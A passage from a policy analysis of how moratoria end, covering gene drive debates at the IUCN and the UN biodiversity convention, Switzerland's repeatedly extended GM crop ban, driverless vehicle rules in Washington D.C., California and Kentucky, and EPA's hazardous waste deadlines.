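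Gene drives are less reliable in practice than in theory, because mutations can make animals resistant and a drive that harms its carriers spreads more slowly. But in 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive that left female mosquitoes sterile had wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. Health researchers hope to use such drives against malaria, and some conservationists hope to use them against invasive rodents on islands. Nobody has a proven way to recall a drive from the wild, and animals carrying one can cross borders.

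### The IUCN's first assessment

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has more than 1,500 members, including 92 states, government agencies, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). They vote on policy at a congress every four years, and their resolutions carry moral weight but are not law. In 2004 the congress called for a moratorium on further releases of GM organisms until they were proven safe beyond reasonable doubt. The resolution has no end date, and farmers have since more than doubled the area they plant with GM crops.

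The 2016 congress in Hawaii asked the IUCN's director general and expert commissions to assess synthetic biology, a broad term for redesigning living things, and especially gene drives. Until then, the IUCN was to refrain from supporting or endorsing gene drive research, including field trials. This moratorium applied only to the IUCN, and its default was continued prohibition. It would end once the assessment was finished, whatever the findings, so the IUCN controlled the work that would lift its own restriction.

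A task force set up in 2018 produced the assessment the following year, much faster than most of the studies in the earlier cases. It concluded that synthetic biology could help or harm conservation depending on its use, so it did not settle whether the IUCN should support gene drives. The ETC Group, which campaigns against many new technologies, accused the assessment of bias because some contributors had links to gene drive research. Revive & Restore, an American non-profit that funds biotechnology for conservation, says it was encouraged to take part in the task force. When a restriction ends as soon as a report is complete, the choice of authors matters a great deal, because opponents have no later decision to contest.

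The next congress, in 2021, began work on a policy. The IUCN trained a "citizens' assembly" of representatives from 15 member organisations, who spent a week writing 80 recommendations. A working group then drafted the policy and received more than 800 comments. Nine years passed between the request for an assessment and the vote on a policy.

### Motion 133

POLLINIS, a French group that protects bees and other wild pollinators, thought the draft policy was too weak. It proposed a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems, with co-sponsors from Benin, Canada, Germany, Pakistan, Switzerland and the Amazon basin. Under the first version of Motion 133, the moratorium would have lasted until the congress voted to lift it.

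Negotiators softened the motion before the IUCN congress in Abu Dhabi voted on it in October 2025. *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (IUCN, 2025), the version that went to the plenary, marks the disputed wording. One alternative title replaced "moratorium" with "precautionary deferment". Another amendment dropped the claim that engineering wild species was incompatible with the IUCN's mission and instead acknowledged disagreement about it. The new text also asked for contained research to continue.

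The motion set no end date. It asked members to consider releasing only products that did not involve modified wild organisms able to reproduce and spread, "until the IUCN World Conservation Congress formally votes to decide otherwise". A disputed phrase in the preamble suggested a different end point, the development of "robust risk assessment frameworks". If both provisions had passed, supporters of a later release could have argued that the frameworks were ready, and opponents could have replied that the congress had not yet voted.

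The study requested in the motion would have done little to help anyone decide. The motion asked the IUCN's commission on environmental law to assess the "legal, ethical and conceptual aspects" of engineering wild species and report to the IUCN's council. The commission had no deadline, and the congress could have lifted the moratorium without its report. Much of the dispute was about ecological risk, which a commission of lawyers was poorly placed to investigate.

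### Arguments about the open end

In the explanatory memorandum published with IUCN's *A moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), the sponsors accepted that reviewing each use separately was valuable where feasible. They argued that this would fail for wild ecosystems because assessors cannot predict effects on a whole ecosystem from changes to a single organism, and nobody could retrieve the organisms if an assessor was wrong. They also wanted time to settle who has the authority to decide on wiping out a population. There is no obvious date by which that question would be settled, which is a reason to end a moratorium by a vote. In *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), Apimondia, the international beekeeping federation, urged its members to support the motion, partly because consumers expect honey to be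 a natural product.

Opponents thought an open-ended moratorium would close off a tool that species might need soon. Wildlife Conservation Society's *WCS Calls on IUCN Congress To Support Responsible Science Based Policy* (2025) called the moratorium "sweeping", and Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025) described it as an attempt by anti-GMO activists to halt innovation. According to Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*, Andrea Crisanti, who works on gene drives against malaria at Imperial College London, feared that an earlier proposed moratorium would scare away funders and prevent field tests.

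If Crisanti was right, the exemption for contained research would have helped less than it appeared to. A funder who pays for laboratory work usually hopes it will lead to a product, and cannot predict when a moratorium will end if ending it requires a majority to change its mind. The sponsors could reply that the IUCN has no power over funders or governments, but that would also have made the moratorium less effective at preventing the releases they feared.

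Scientists were divided too. More than 100 signed an open letter asking the IUCN not to rule out gene editing, while more than 100 scientists and conservation experts supported another letter in favour of the moratorium, according to *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), an article by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food.

### A one-vote defeat

On 14 October, 88% of votes favoured a policy under which the IUCN's members would judge uses of synthetic biology case by case. IUCN (2025) said the policy neither supported nor opposed the technology. Delegates had considered reconciling the policy with Motion 133 but decided to vote on the two separately.

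The next day the Minderoo foundation, an Australian member, tried to have Motion 133 ruled out of order, arguing that it conflicted with a UN decision on synthetic biology. After a long debate, members approved all five amendments, then rejected the amended motion. IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) don't include totals, but GMWatch and Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* both report that the motion lost by one vote.

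The order of the votes may have mattered, since members already knew that rejecting the moratorium would leave the case-by-case policy in place. In bargaining models, this fallback is the reversion point. A member who would have chosen a moratorium over no policy at all could now vote against the moratorium and still have a policy. Nobody can tell whether this changed any votes, but the result was so close that one or two would have been enough to change it.

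If the moratorium had passed that vote, the same evenly divided membership would have needed a majority to lift it, at the next congress in 2029 at the earliest. IUCN motions need separate majorities among government members and other members, so lifting the moratorium could have been harder than adopting it if either group had hesitated.

Supporters of the moratorium did gain something from the resolution that adopted the policy, which also called on IUCN's director general and commissions to promote additional precautionary safeguards on releasing GM wild organisms (IUCN, 2025). Governments can also stop a release without a moratorium. In August 2025, a non-profit released 16,000 GM mosquitoes in Burkina Faso for malaria research, and the authorities shut the project down a week later, Grist reported. Those mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive, so they would have died out by themselves.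 If they had carried one, an order to stop might have come too late.

### The UN convention's conditions

Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty that almost every country except the United States has joined, have also considered a gene drive moratorium. Campaigners asked for one at the 2016 meeting in Mexico. Some countries supported it, but in the final agreement members only urged caution in field tests.

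Two years later, in Egypt, the parties agreed that governments should consider releasing a gene drive organism, even as an experiment, only under three conditions:

- Somebody has carried out a scientifically sound risk assessment of that case.
- Measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm, as appropriate.
- Where appropriate, those responsible have sought or obtained the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

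The decision also recognised that "research and analysis are needed" before anyone considers a release, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees Precautionary Approach Synthetic Biology* (2018).

Observers interpreted the outcome differently. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) described it as rejecting a "moratorium-like decision". Grens's *No Ban on Gene Drives* quoted the campaigner Jim Thomas, who called it "a very cautionary and concerned decision". Both readings are reasonable. The decision rules out a release until someone has done the assessment, which resembles a default of prohibition. But each government judges for itself whether the conditions are met, so a single willing government could allow a release that spreads to its neighbours.

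The convention's older moratoria suggest how an open-ended one on gene drives might have worked. In 2000 the parties recommended against field tests of "terminator" crops, GM plants engineered to produce sterile seeds, until adequate scientific data could justify them. They reaffirmed this recommendation in 2006, after some governments had pressed for case-by-case review, and had still not lifted it 25 years after adopting it. In 2010 they adopted a similar restriction on geoengineering (large-scale attempts to alter the climate), which also remained in place. The parties make such decisions by consensus, so any one of nearly 200 governments can in effect block them. This helps explain why the older moratoria have lasted and why campaigners could not get a new one for gene drives.

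The parties ordered more study. A group of experts assessed five subjects, including gene drives against disease-carrying and invasive species, and recommended further in-depth assessments, according to Third World Network, a Malaysia-based organisation critical of the technology. Countries then disagreed about whether to continue. The 2018 conditions applied whatever the experts found, so they would stay in place even if the work was never finished.

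The dispute carried over to the convention's October 2026 meeting in Yerevan, Armenia. Preparatory talks in Nairobi ran out of time, and Third World Network reported that the draft decision on synthetic biology was still "heavily bracketed", meaning that countries had not agreed on much of its wording. In Yerevan, the parties adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of GM organisms. CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists both without describing their terms, and does not mention a gene drive moratorium. Adopting one would have been a major reversal after the refusals of 2016 and 2018, so the omission is fairly good evidence that the parties did not. They next meet in Ecuador in 2028.

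### Switzerland's five-year ban

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a change to the constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures. On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of voters approved an initiative to keep Swiss farming free of GM plants and animals for five years, although the government and parliament had recommended rejecting it. The ban would end in November 2010 unless extended. It did not cover research trials or imports of approved GM food and animal feed.

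Had the ban expired, companies would still have needed official approval under the Gene Technology Act before selling GM seed to farmers. The ban in effect stopped the authorities from giving that approval. As in Maryland, permission by default meant that officials could again approve applications.

Soon after the vote, the government commissioned a study from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main research funder, although the constitutional text did not require one. National Research Programme 59 (NRP 59) had a budget of 12 million Swiss francs for about 30 projects on the benefits and risks of GM plants. The research began in 2007 and was due to finish after the ban's original end date.

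Because the ban exempted research, scientists could collect evidence in Swiss fields while it lasted, which New York's schools cannot do with facial recognition. They planted wheat engineered to resist mildew, a fungal disease, at sites near Zurich and Lausanne. Some of the wheat did well in the greenhouse, but outdoors two of the four lines in one experiment yielded up to 56% less than comparable unmodified plants and were far more prone to ergot, another fungal disease.

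The trials were expensive partly because people attacked them. Masked activists destroyed plants at the Zurich site in 2008. The political scientist Thomas Bernauer and colleagues calculated that for every franc spent on the research itself, the trials cost another 78 centimes in security, 31 in biosafety measures and 17 in government supervision. Opposition and regulation therefore more than doubled the cost of research that the moratorium allowed.

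NRP 59 published its conclusions in August 2012. The researchers had also reviewed more than 1,000 earlier studies. They found no evidence that the GM plants then in commercial use harmed health or the environment, and judged that GM and conventional crops could coexist in Switzerland if farmers followed suitable rules. But they expected the available GM crops to bring Swiss farmers only modest economic benefits.

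### Five extensions

By the time the report appeared, parliament had already extended the ban once. It has extended it four more times since:

| Decision | New end date | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2013 | To wait for the results of NRP 59 |
| 2012 | End of 2017 | Doubts among consumers and farmers, and time to prepare rules on coexistence |
| 2017 | End of 2021 | Continued public scepticism and little benefit to farming |
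| 2021–22 | End of 2025 | Open questions about newer methods such as gene editing |
| 2025 | End of 2030 | Time to finish a separate law on plants bred with the newer methods |

Only the first extension depended on the study. Parliament agreed to the second less than four months after the researchers published their reassuring conclusions. The reasons for extending the ban then shifted from safety to public demand, and later to a newer technology that was not the main subject of NRP 59. If the current end date holds, the ban, originally set for five years, will have lasted 25.

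The first extension also made the later ones easier. Parliament let the original constitutional ban expire and put a new one in the Gene Technology Act. Changing the constitution requires a national vote, but the two chambers can change the act by ordinary majorities. Opponents could have forced a referendum with 50,000 signatures but did not. The government has no veto, so an extension needs the agreement of only the two chambers. Even so, by the veto-point calculation, five extensions in a row would be very unlikely unless most members of both chambers wanted the ban to continue.

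Unfinished rules gave hesitant legislators another reason to extend the moratorium. In 2016 the Swiss government proposed detailed rules for keeping GM and conventional crops apart, including the option of GM-free areas. Parliament rejected them and prolonged the ban. If it had lapsed, the authorities could have received applications before there were detailed rules on matters such as the distance between fields. Maryland's legislators also had no new rules in place as their fracking moratorium neared its end, and they chose to keep fracking out.

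The study's findings on benefits may have mattered more than its findings on safety. Farmers were already earning money from Swiss food's GM-free reputation and had little to gain from the available GM crops, so the Swiss Farmers' Union supported the ban. Seed companies had little reason to fight it because the Swiss market was small. A study that finds a product safe but not very useful to its likely buyers creates little pressure to lift a ban, even if nobody disputes the science.

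Swiss politicians might also have kept GM crops out under any default. Since 2015, European Union countries have been able to opt out of growing an approved GM crop, and more than half promptly did so. This suggests that public opinion mattered more than the expiry date. The results of NRP 59 might still have prevented a permanent ban, which parliament has never adopted.

The expiry date did force parliament to return to the subject. During the debate on the fourth extension, some legislators wanted to exempt gene-edited plants that contain no foreign genes. Parliament kept these plants under the ban but told the government to propose, by mid-2024, a system for approving them. The government missed that deadline and published a draft law in April 2025, eight months before the ban was due to end. Parliament then extended the ban by five years, so the new law no longer had to be ready by the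 original end date.

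## Driverless vehicles in Washington, D.C. and California

The bans on driverless vehicles in Washington, D.C. and on driverless heavy trucks in California have no end date, unlike the Swiss ban on growing GM crops, whose end date parliament has moved five times. In both U.S. jurisdictions, companies may not operate these vehicles until officials create a permit for them, so prohibition continues by default if nobody writes the rules.

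Engineers grade automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must supervise it constantly. At level 4, it needs no driver within set limits, such as a mapped city or good weather. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, operate at level 4. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the best-known robotaxi service.

### Washington's overdue report

The District of Columbia has the powers of both a state and a city over its roads. In 2018, its council ordered a study of how driverless vehicles would affect the city. The District Department of Transportation (DDOT) and other agencies published the study in April 2020, with recommendations on subjects from public safety to city revenue, according to the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Study*.

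Eight months later the council unanimously passed a second law, which called for another report. The two-sentence study clause, in the D.C. Code's *Report on full deployment of autonomous vehicles*, gave DDOT one year from 1 October 2021 to send the council recommendations to "safely accommodate" driverless vehicles on public roads, and allowed it to attach draft legislation. The clause set no penalty for lateness and did not tie the vehicles' legal status to the report, so submitting it on time would not have made driverless taxis legal. The report was late, but that did not stop the council from legalising them.

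The same law separately directed DDOT to set up permits for testing, including tests with nobody in the vehicle. DDOT published draft rules in January 2022 but never finalised them. It published a second draft in November 2024 and had still not opened applications by April 2026 (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, 2026).

Companies tested in the city anyway, with people at the wheel. When Waymo and others arrived in early 2024, the District had no permit system or formal rules. In March 2024 the council passed an emergency law that barred testing without a human in the vehicle until DDOT had a permit program. Emergency and temporary laws in the District expire, so the council had to keep renewing the ban until a permanent version took effect in March 2025. The permanent ban did not need renewal, and DDOT could lift it by opening its permit program.

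DDOT also missed the October 2022 deadline for the report. The fullest account is Masley's blog post *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?*, which argues for legalising robotaxis. Masley found no public explanation for the delay in 2022 or 2023. According to an archived city web page, DDOT was still trying to hire a consultant in July 2024, 21 months after the deadline. DDOT later blamed budget cuts, and others blamed Congress, which froze nearly $1 billion of the District's money in March 2025, when the report was already more than two years late.

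In April 2026, DDOT released an interim research paper. Its consultants, Buckley and colleagues, reviewed published work and laws in other places, and interviewed officials and companies. They did most of this between July and December 2024, and they warn that some of the information may be dated. They left recommendations, the one thing the law required, to a final report.

DDOT (2026) promised a further report that summer on how to legislate for and introduce driverless vehicles. The mayor's office said the report would include legislative recommendations, according to Axios' *D.C. to release major robotaxi study this summer*. The report does not appear to have come out, and detailed accounts of a council hearing in July and of a revised bill in November do not mention it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, treats the April paper as the report the council had requested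 and complains that it contains no specific recommendations for the city, in its *Comment on the Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026*.

### How the report became a condition

Kenyan McDuffie, then a council member, introduced a bill in July 2025 to let fully driverless vehicles operate. It went to the transportation committee and never had a hearing. Charles Allen, who chairs the committee, wanted DDOT's report first.

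The 2020 law did not require Allen's condition. The condition had much the same effect as a later-of clause without a date, because the ban would last at least until DDOT finished its work. New York's legislature wrote a similar condition into its ban on biometric technology in schools, but Allen imposed his as a committee chair and could drop it without a vote.

Allen had reasons to wait for DDOT's report. A driverless taxi law has to settle who is liable for a crash and how police stop a car with no driver, and a council might well want expert advice on both. Allen also argued that legalisation without DDOT's analysis would be unsafe, and might achieve nothing if DDOT then refused to issue permits. DDOT's record on testing permits supports the second point. But if DDOT may never act, a law that sets deadlines for it is better than waiting for its report.

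Officials could also easily shift responsibility. Allen blamed Mayor Muriel Bowser, who oversees DDOT, for the missing permits. An unnamed official in Bowser's office told Axios "It's not us" and praised DDOT's diligence. Stephanie Dock, who manages DDOT's work on autonomous vehicles, told a 2025 panel that the industry was changing faster than the department could write rules. DDOT, the mayor and Allen could each prolong the ban by doing nothing, without having to defend a decision to keep it.

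Waymo had the most to gain from a finished report, and it lobbied, but it had little power to produce one because the law gave the work to DDOT. The fracking industry was in a similar position in Maryland and New York, where state officials controlled the pace of the studies. Washington's delay is further evidence that continuing a prohibition by default does not speed up a study that the industry does not control.

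### Allen's bill

On 1 May 2026, sixteen days after the interim paper, Allen introduced a bill to legalise commercial driverless vehicles. The letter accompanying the D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) states that progress on a driverless testing permit "has stalled", but does not mention the missing recommendations or explain why Allen no longer needed them. The interim paper may have been enough for him, or pressure from Waymo's supporters may have changed his mind.

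The bill replaced the report with a road-testing requirement. A company would have to spend at least 180 days in the city's testing programme and record 250,000 miles there before applying for a commercial permit. DDOT could refuse a complete application from a company in good standing only if its vehicles posed an unreasonable risk to public safety, which the bill defined as a greater risk of injury or death than "a human driver of average competence" presents. This is a much clearer test than the "compelling new evidence" that English ministers wanted before lifting their fracking moratorium.

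Still, local testing could not show whether a company met it. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so even a dangerous system would probably kill nobody in 250,000 miles. Tests in Washington could show how the cars handle motorcades, protests and power cuts. Evidence about deaths and serious injuries would have to come from cities with large fleets, and the bill allowed DDOT to consider a company's record elsewhere.

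Companies could not launch an app-based ride service before 1 January 2028, and would have to submit a plan to DDOT first.

Allen unveiled a revised version on 10 November. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) compares it with the original.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before a company applies | 180 days and 250,000 miles | 90 days and 75,000 driverless miles |
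| Fleet size | 200 vehicles per company until DDOT approves an expansion plan | 200 per company and 800 citywide, unless the council passes a new law |
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Fee for a first permit | $5 million | $750 per vehicle |
| Charge per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| If DDOT misses the deadline for deciding on a commercial application | DDOT explains the delay in writing and lengthens any permit it later grants | The application counts as approved |
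| Privately owned driverless cars | Manufacturers register and accept liability for crashes | DDOT studies them by 2028 |

The new rule on late decisions is a statutory hammer. Under the May version, DDOT could miss its 90-day deadline with almost no consequence. Under the November version, an application would have been approved automatically if DDOT did not decide in time, though the wider ban would have stayed in place by default. An overworked department might therefore have let an unsafe operator through. As a partial safeguard, the revised bill let DDOT stop a company immediately if it posed an imminent threat.

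As Rogers describes it, the hammer would apply once a company had submitted an application. DDOT would have had 60 days to publish the application for driverless testing and 225 days to open applications for commercial service, with no automatic consequence if it missed either deadline. Its worst delay since 2020 had come at this stage, before companies could apply, so the hammer would not have covered it.

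### The committee vote

The committee heard more than 80 witnesses over ten hours on 13 July. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) reports that most of the support came from industry, business groups and community groups, though many supporters disliked the fees, the cap on fleets and the wait until 2028. Most opponents were labour unions and rideshare drivers, who were concerned about safety and the jobs of about 35,000 gig workers.

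The November revisions would cut permit fees for a full fleet of 200 vehicles from $5 million to $150,000. They would also give rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively, which independent contractors generally lack under federal law, and use some of the revenue to retrain those who lost work. Rogers, who writes for a think tank that follows driverless vehicle policy closely, considered this combination unprecedented for a city.

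The bill still died on 12 November when the committee deadlocked, as Bash (2026) reported in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. The dispute was more about jobs and timing than safety. Collins (2026) puts employment first in the headline, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*.

The missing report would probably not have broken the deadlock. In 2020 the council had asked DDOT how to deploy the vehicles safely, but not how they would affect drivers' livelihoods. Allen's bill ordered a report on taxi and rideshare jobs, but DDOT would have had 180 days after the law took effect to publish it. The May version set the same deadline for opening commercial permits. Council members worried about jobs therefore had to vote before they could read the report. Switzerland's GM crop research was similarly limited, because it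 reassured people about safety when the stronger objections were about other things.

A tied vote leaves the default in place. If the council had voted in 2020 to legalise driverless taxis from October 2023 unless it later decided otherwise, the same deadlock would have allowed Waymo to operate. Opponents would have needed a majority to cap fleets or fund retraining, and Allen would have had less reason to offer the unions anything.

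The delay may also have changed who makes the next decision. Bowser's successor takes office in January 2027 and will control DDOT. Masley described Janeese Lewis George, a council member endorsed by several unions, as the likely winner. She said in February 2026 that the city was not "ready for Waymo at this moment". Rogers estimates that paid rides would not have begun before 2028 even if the council had passed the November bill. The mayor would still have had to sign it, the council would have had to fund it, and Congress would have had 30 days to review it.

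### Boston's proposed condition

Waiting for a study was one politician's policy in Washington, but eight city councillors in Boston worked on an ordinance that would make such a wait law. According to Masley, the ordinance would require the city to study the effect on jobs first, require a human safety operator in every vehicle, and bar commercial service until an advisory board agreed. The board would have to include the App Drivers Union, the Teamsters (who represent many truck drivers) and two other labour organisations. A Waymo spokesperson said the city would be banning driverless vehicles "based entirely on vibes".

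The ordinance was still a proposal in spring 2026. The delay did not immediately threaten Boston's drivers, because Waymo had no commercial service there. Fischer and Reinstein wrote in August that major East Coast cities had not yet authorised widespread driverless ride services.

Masley argues that a demand to study the effect on jobs first often works as a ban, because politicians can arrange the study so that it never recommends going ahead. That may be unfair to some politicians, since a board with union members could agree to driverless taxis in return for retraining or a slow start, much as Allen proposed. But if the people who would lose work also control the study and its timetable, they have little reason to finish it. Critics of the IUCN's synthetic biology assessment made the opposite complaint, that some contributors had links to gene drive research.

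### California's cars

A 2012 California law also left the decision to a department, requiring the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules by the start of 2015 for testing and operating autonomous vehicles. The rules that let companies use cars without a driver took effect in April 2018, more than three years late. Driverless cars remained prohibited until then, as they still are in Washington.

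But California's department finished its work. The state's utilities commission, which licenses ride services, then authorised robotaxis in stages. In August 2023 it approved Waymo's commercial service over the formal objections of San Francisco's transport agencies. The city sued, and an appeals court upheld the approval.

In California, Masley credits a regulatory process with a defined timetable and a state framework that overrode local opposition. San Francisco could object but could not block the service. Washington's elected council fills both the state and local roles, so the members who hear from worried drivers also decide whether to allow the service. California's department also had the advantage that many of the companies were based in the state and had been testing there for years. The comparison cannot separate these causes, but it shows that a default prohibition can end when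 a body required to write rules does so.

Allowing robotaxis also produced evidence about public opinion that a ban could not have. Masley cites polling in which their net favourability in San Francisco (the share of people who viewed them favourably minus the share who did not) rose from −7% in mid-2023 to +38% in mid-2025. By then, 67% of residents supported letting them continue. The polls suggest that opposition before a launch is a poor guide to opposition afterwards, though they do not prove that riding in the cars changed people's minds, because the technology and the companies also changed over those two years.

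### California's trucks

The 2018 rules excluded vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, from large delivery trucks to articulated lorries, so driverless heavy trucks stayed illegal while robotaxis spread. The exclusion was in the department's own rules, so the department could remove it without going back to the legislature.

The Teamsters wanted stronger restrictions. In 2023 the legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a trained human on board every heavy autonomous truck while the department studied the technology and prepared a report. The report would have been due in 2029 or five years after testing began, whichever was later, and only if the legislature funded it.

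These conditions could have delayed the report for a long time. Nobody could test a heavy autonomous truck in California until the department changed its rules. If testing had begun in 2027, the report would not have been due until 2032, and if the department had never allowed testing, the five-year period would never have started. A legislature that opposed driverless trucks could also have avoided the report by not funding it. New York's later-of clause for schools included a fixed date, but here both the due date and the duty to report depended on further decisions.

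Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying the department already had enough authority to regulate the trucks. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024.

Driverless trucks remained illegal after both vetoes, and under the bills they would also have stayed illegal until somebody acted to allow them. The bills would have taken that decision away from a department that answers to the governor. Newsom could therefore veto the bills with little immediate risk to public safety or truckers' jobs, as one would expect when the reversion point is also a ban. Supporters still had good reason to want them, because a department can rewrite its rules more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute.

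The department began to use that power in April 2025, when it proposed rules to let companies test heavy trucks and later apply to deploy them. Companies would move through stages, starting with a safety driver on board, so adopting the rules would not by itself put trucks without drivers on California's highways. Driverless freight has grown elsewhere, and Buckley and colleagues list automated freight operations in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas but not California. California's truckers have kept their protection into 2026 even though both bills failed, but that protection now depends on the department's rules and on how fast companies pass the tests.

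### Kentucky's expiry date

Kentucky appears to be the only one of these places where driverless use becomes legal automatically when the deadline passes. In 2024 the Kentucky General Assembly legalised fully autonomous vehicles but required a human driver until 31 July 2026 in any that weighed more than 62,000 pounds (about 28 tonnes), including its trailer. The law was therefore a two-year moratorium on driverless use of the heaviest trucks, while lighter vehicles could run without a driver from the start.

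The temporary rule helped win a close vote. The bill passed 20 to 18 on the last night before a recess, according to WEKU's *After stalling, autonomous vehicle bill made it to the finish line* (2024). Josh Bray, the bill's House sponsor, told Government Technology that the two years gave the state "flexibility to study the issue" with a driver in the vehicle, and that legislators could extend the requirement if they thought it necessary. The rule did not require a report.

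Opponents of driverless trucks then had to win a majority before the driver requirement expired. A 2025 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly would have kept the requirement until July 2031 but did not become law. The General Assembly's *House Bill 223* (2026) went further and would have banned any driverless vehicle that needs an operator with a commercial licence. It went to the House transportation committee on 14 January, and LegiPlex's *Kentucky House Bill HB223* (2026), a legislative tracking page, showed no later action by June. The statute the General Assembly published in May still ended the requirement on 31 July.

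Kentucky does not appear to have extended its ban on running the heaviest trucks without a driver, so companies have been able to do so since August 2026. They must first file a plan with the state's transport department and police that explains how officers should deal with the vehicle. It is unclear whether any company has filed one, and the lapse may not have changed much on the roads yet.

Supporters of driverless trucks in Kentucky had to win only one close vote. To get the law passed, they accepted a requirement to keep a driver on board for two years, and then they could wait for it to expire. In California, AB 316 would have kept the driver on board until after a report that might never have been written. Kentucky legislators had the same concerns about safety and jobs and could have renewed their requirement during two regular sessions, but the bills to do so failed and the requirement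 expired without a vote.

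## How well the required studies were done

Washington's transportation department was more than three years late with its report on driverless vehicles. The table compares that record with those of the other moratoria that required a study. It omits California's body-camera ban and Kentucky's truck rule because neither law ordered one.

| Moratorium | Default during the study | Study due | Study delivered | Evidence | Did the decision follow the study? |
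|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, fracking | Prohibition, by the governor's policy | August 2014 | December 2014 | Reviews, plus estimates of effects on jobs and health | No. Officials judged the risks manageable, and the legislature later banned fracking |
| New York, fracking | Prohibition | No date | December 2014 (health), 2015 (environment) | Published research and talks with other states | Yes. Health officials advised against fracking, and the state banned it |
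| Germany, shale gas | Prohibition | Yearly from June 2018 | Yearly from 2019 | Foreign experience; no test wells | No. The experts judged the risks manageable, and the ban stayed |
| England, fracking | Prohibition | None ordered | September 2022, at a minister's request | Published research | No. Scientists reported little progress, and ministers lifted the moratorium |
| New York, biometrics in schools | Prohibition | No date | August 2023 | Published research and consultation | Mostly. The commissioner banned facial recognition and allowed other methods |
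| Colorado, facial recognition in schools | Permission | October 2023 | December 2023 | None | The task force made no findings |
| Switzerland, GM crops | Permission | No date in the ban | August 2012 | New field trials and a review of over 1,000 studies | No. The findings were reassuring, and parliament kept extending the ban |
| IUCN, gene drives | Prohibition, on the IUCN's own support | Requested in 2016 | 2019 | Published research | The authors took no side, and the restriction ended |
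| Washington, D.C., driverless vehicles | Prohibition | October 2022 | Interim paper in April 2026 | Published research and interviews | No recommendations yet |

All four bodies with a fixed deadline missed it. Colorado's task force, working under a permission default, was 11 weeks late and had nothing to report. The other three worked while a prohibition stayed in force and were between four months and more than three years late. Two permission defaults are too few to show which default produces faster studies, but nothing here suggests that a standing prohibition hurries officials.

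Only the Swiss government paid for field experiments on the technology itself. Its research budget was roughly a thousand times what Colorado's legislature gave its task force for the first year. Both bans were set to lapse into permission, so money explains the difference between the two studies better than the default does. An exemption for research also helped the Swiss scientists, though nobody drilled test wells under a similar exemption in Germany.

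Reassuring studies had little effect on the law. Officials or researchers in Maryland, Germany and Switzerland concluded that the technology was safe or that regulators could manage its risks, but legislators in all three places still barred it. The clearest cases of a decision following a study are the two in New York, where each study supported keeping a ban already in force.

### One agency under different penalties

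These cases are hard to compare because they differ in technology, politics and budget. American hazardous waste law allows a better comparison, because Congress gave one agency similar tasks with different penalties for lateness.

In 1976 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate hazardous waste. By 1984 many members thought the agency had moved too slowly, and Congress amended the law to ban companies from burying untreated waste or pumping it underground. The ban took effect on different dates for different wastes. Once it covered a waste, a company could put that waste in the ground only if it met an EPA treatment standard, or if the company could show that nothing would leak out for as long as the waste stayed hazardous.

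If EPA missed the deadline for setting a standard, some wastes were banned entirely from land disposal under a statutory hammer. Others faced only a mild restriction, which people in the industry called a "soft hammer". A company could still put these wastes in a landfill or waste pond if the site met the technical requirements for new ones and the company certified that it had looked for treatment and was using the best practical option. Wastes that EPA added to its list after 1984 faced no automatic consequence.

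EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* (1989) gives the schedule, and EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* covers the later history.

| Wastes | Date | Consequence if EPA set no standard | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Full ban | Issued standards on 7 November 1986 |
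| Liquid wastes with cyanides, metals or strong acids, and some others | 8 July 1987 | Full ban | Set standards for some that day; the ban took effect for others |
| First third of the remaining list | 8 August 1988 | Mild restriction | Set standards for some that day |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Mild restriction | Set standards for some, effective that day |
| Last third and everything left over | 8 May 1990 | Full ban | Issued standards that day |
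| Wastes listed after the 1984 law | Six months after listing | None | Missed the deadlines |

EPA put off much of the work where the penalty was mild. *U.S. WASTE DISPOSAL DEADLINES APPROACHING* (Oil & Gas Journal, March 1990) reported a waste company manager's count that EPA had set standards for 121 wastes since 1986 and that more than 415 were due within about two months. The agency issued its last rule on the day of the deadline. According to EPA (1990), that rule covered 349 listed wastes and any unlisted waste that was toxic, corrosive, reactive or easily ignited.

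EPA faced no penalty for missing its dates for the newly listed wastes, and it missed them. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued, and EPA agreed to a schedule in a court-enforceable settlement. It issued four more sets of rules between 1991 and 1998, partly to meet that schedule. These wastes are the best comparison in the law, since the same agency had to set the same kind of standard. The comparison is imperfect, though, because EPA may have neglected them while rushing to meet the harsher deadlines in the late 1980s.

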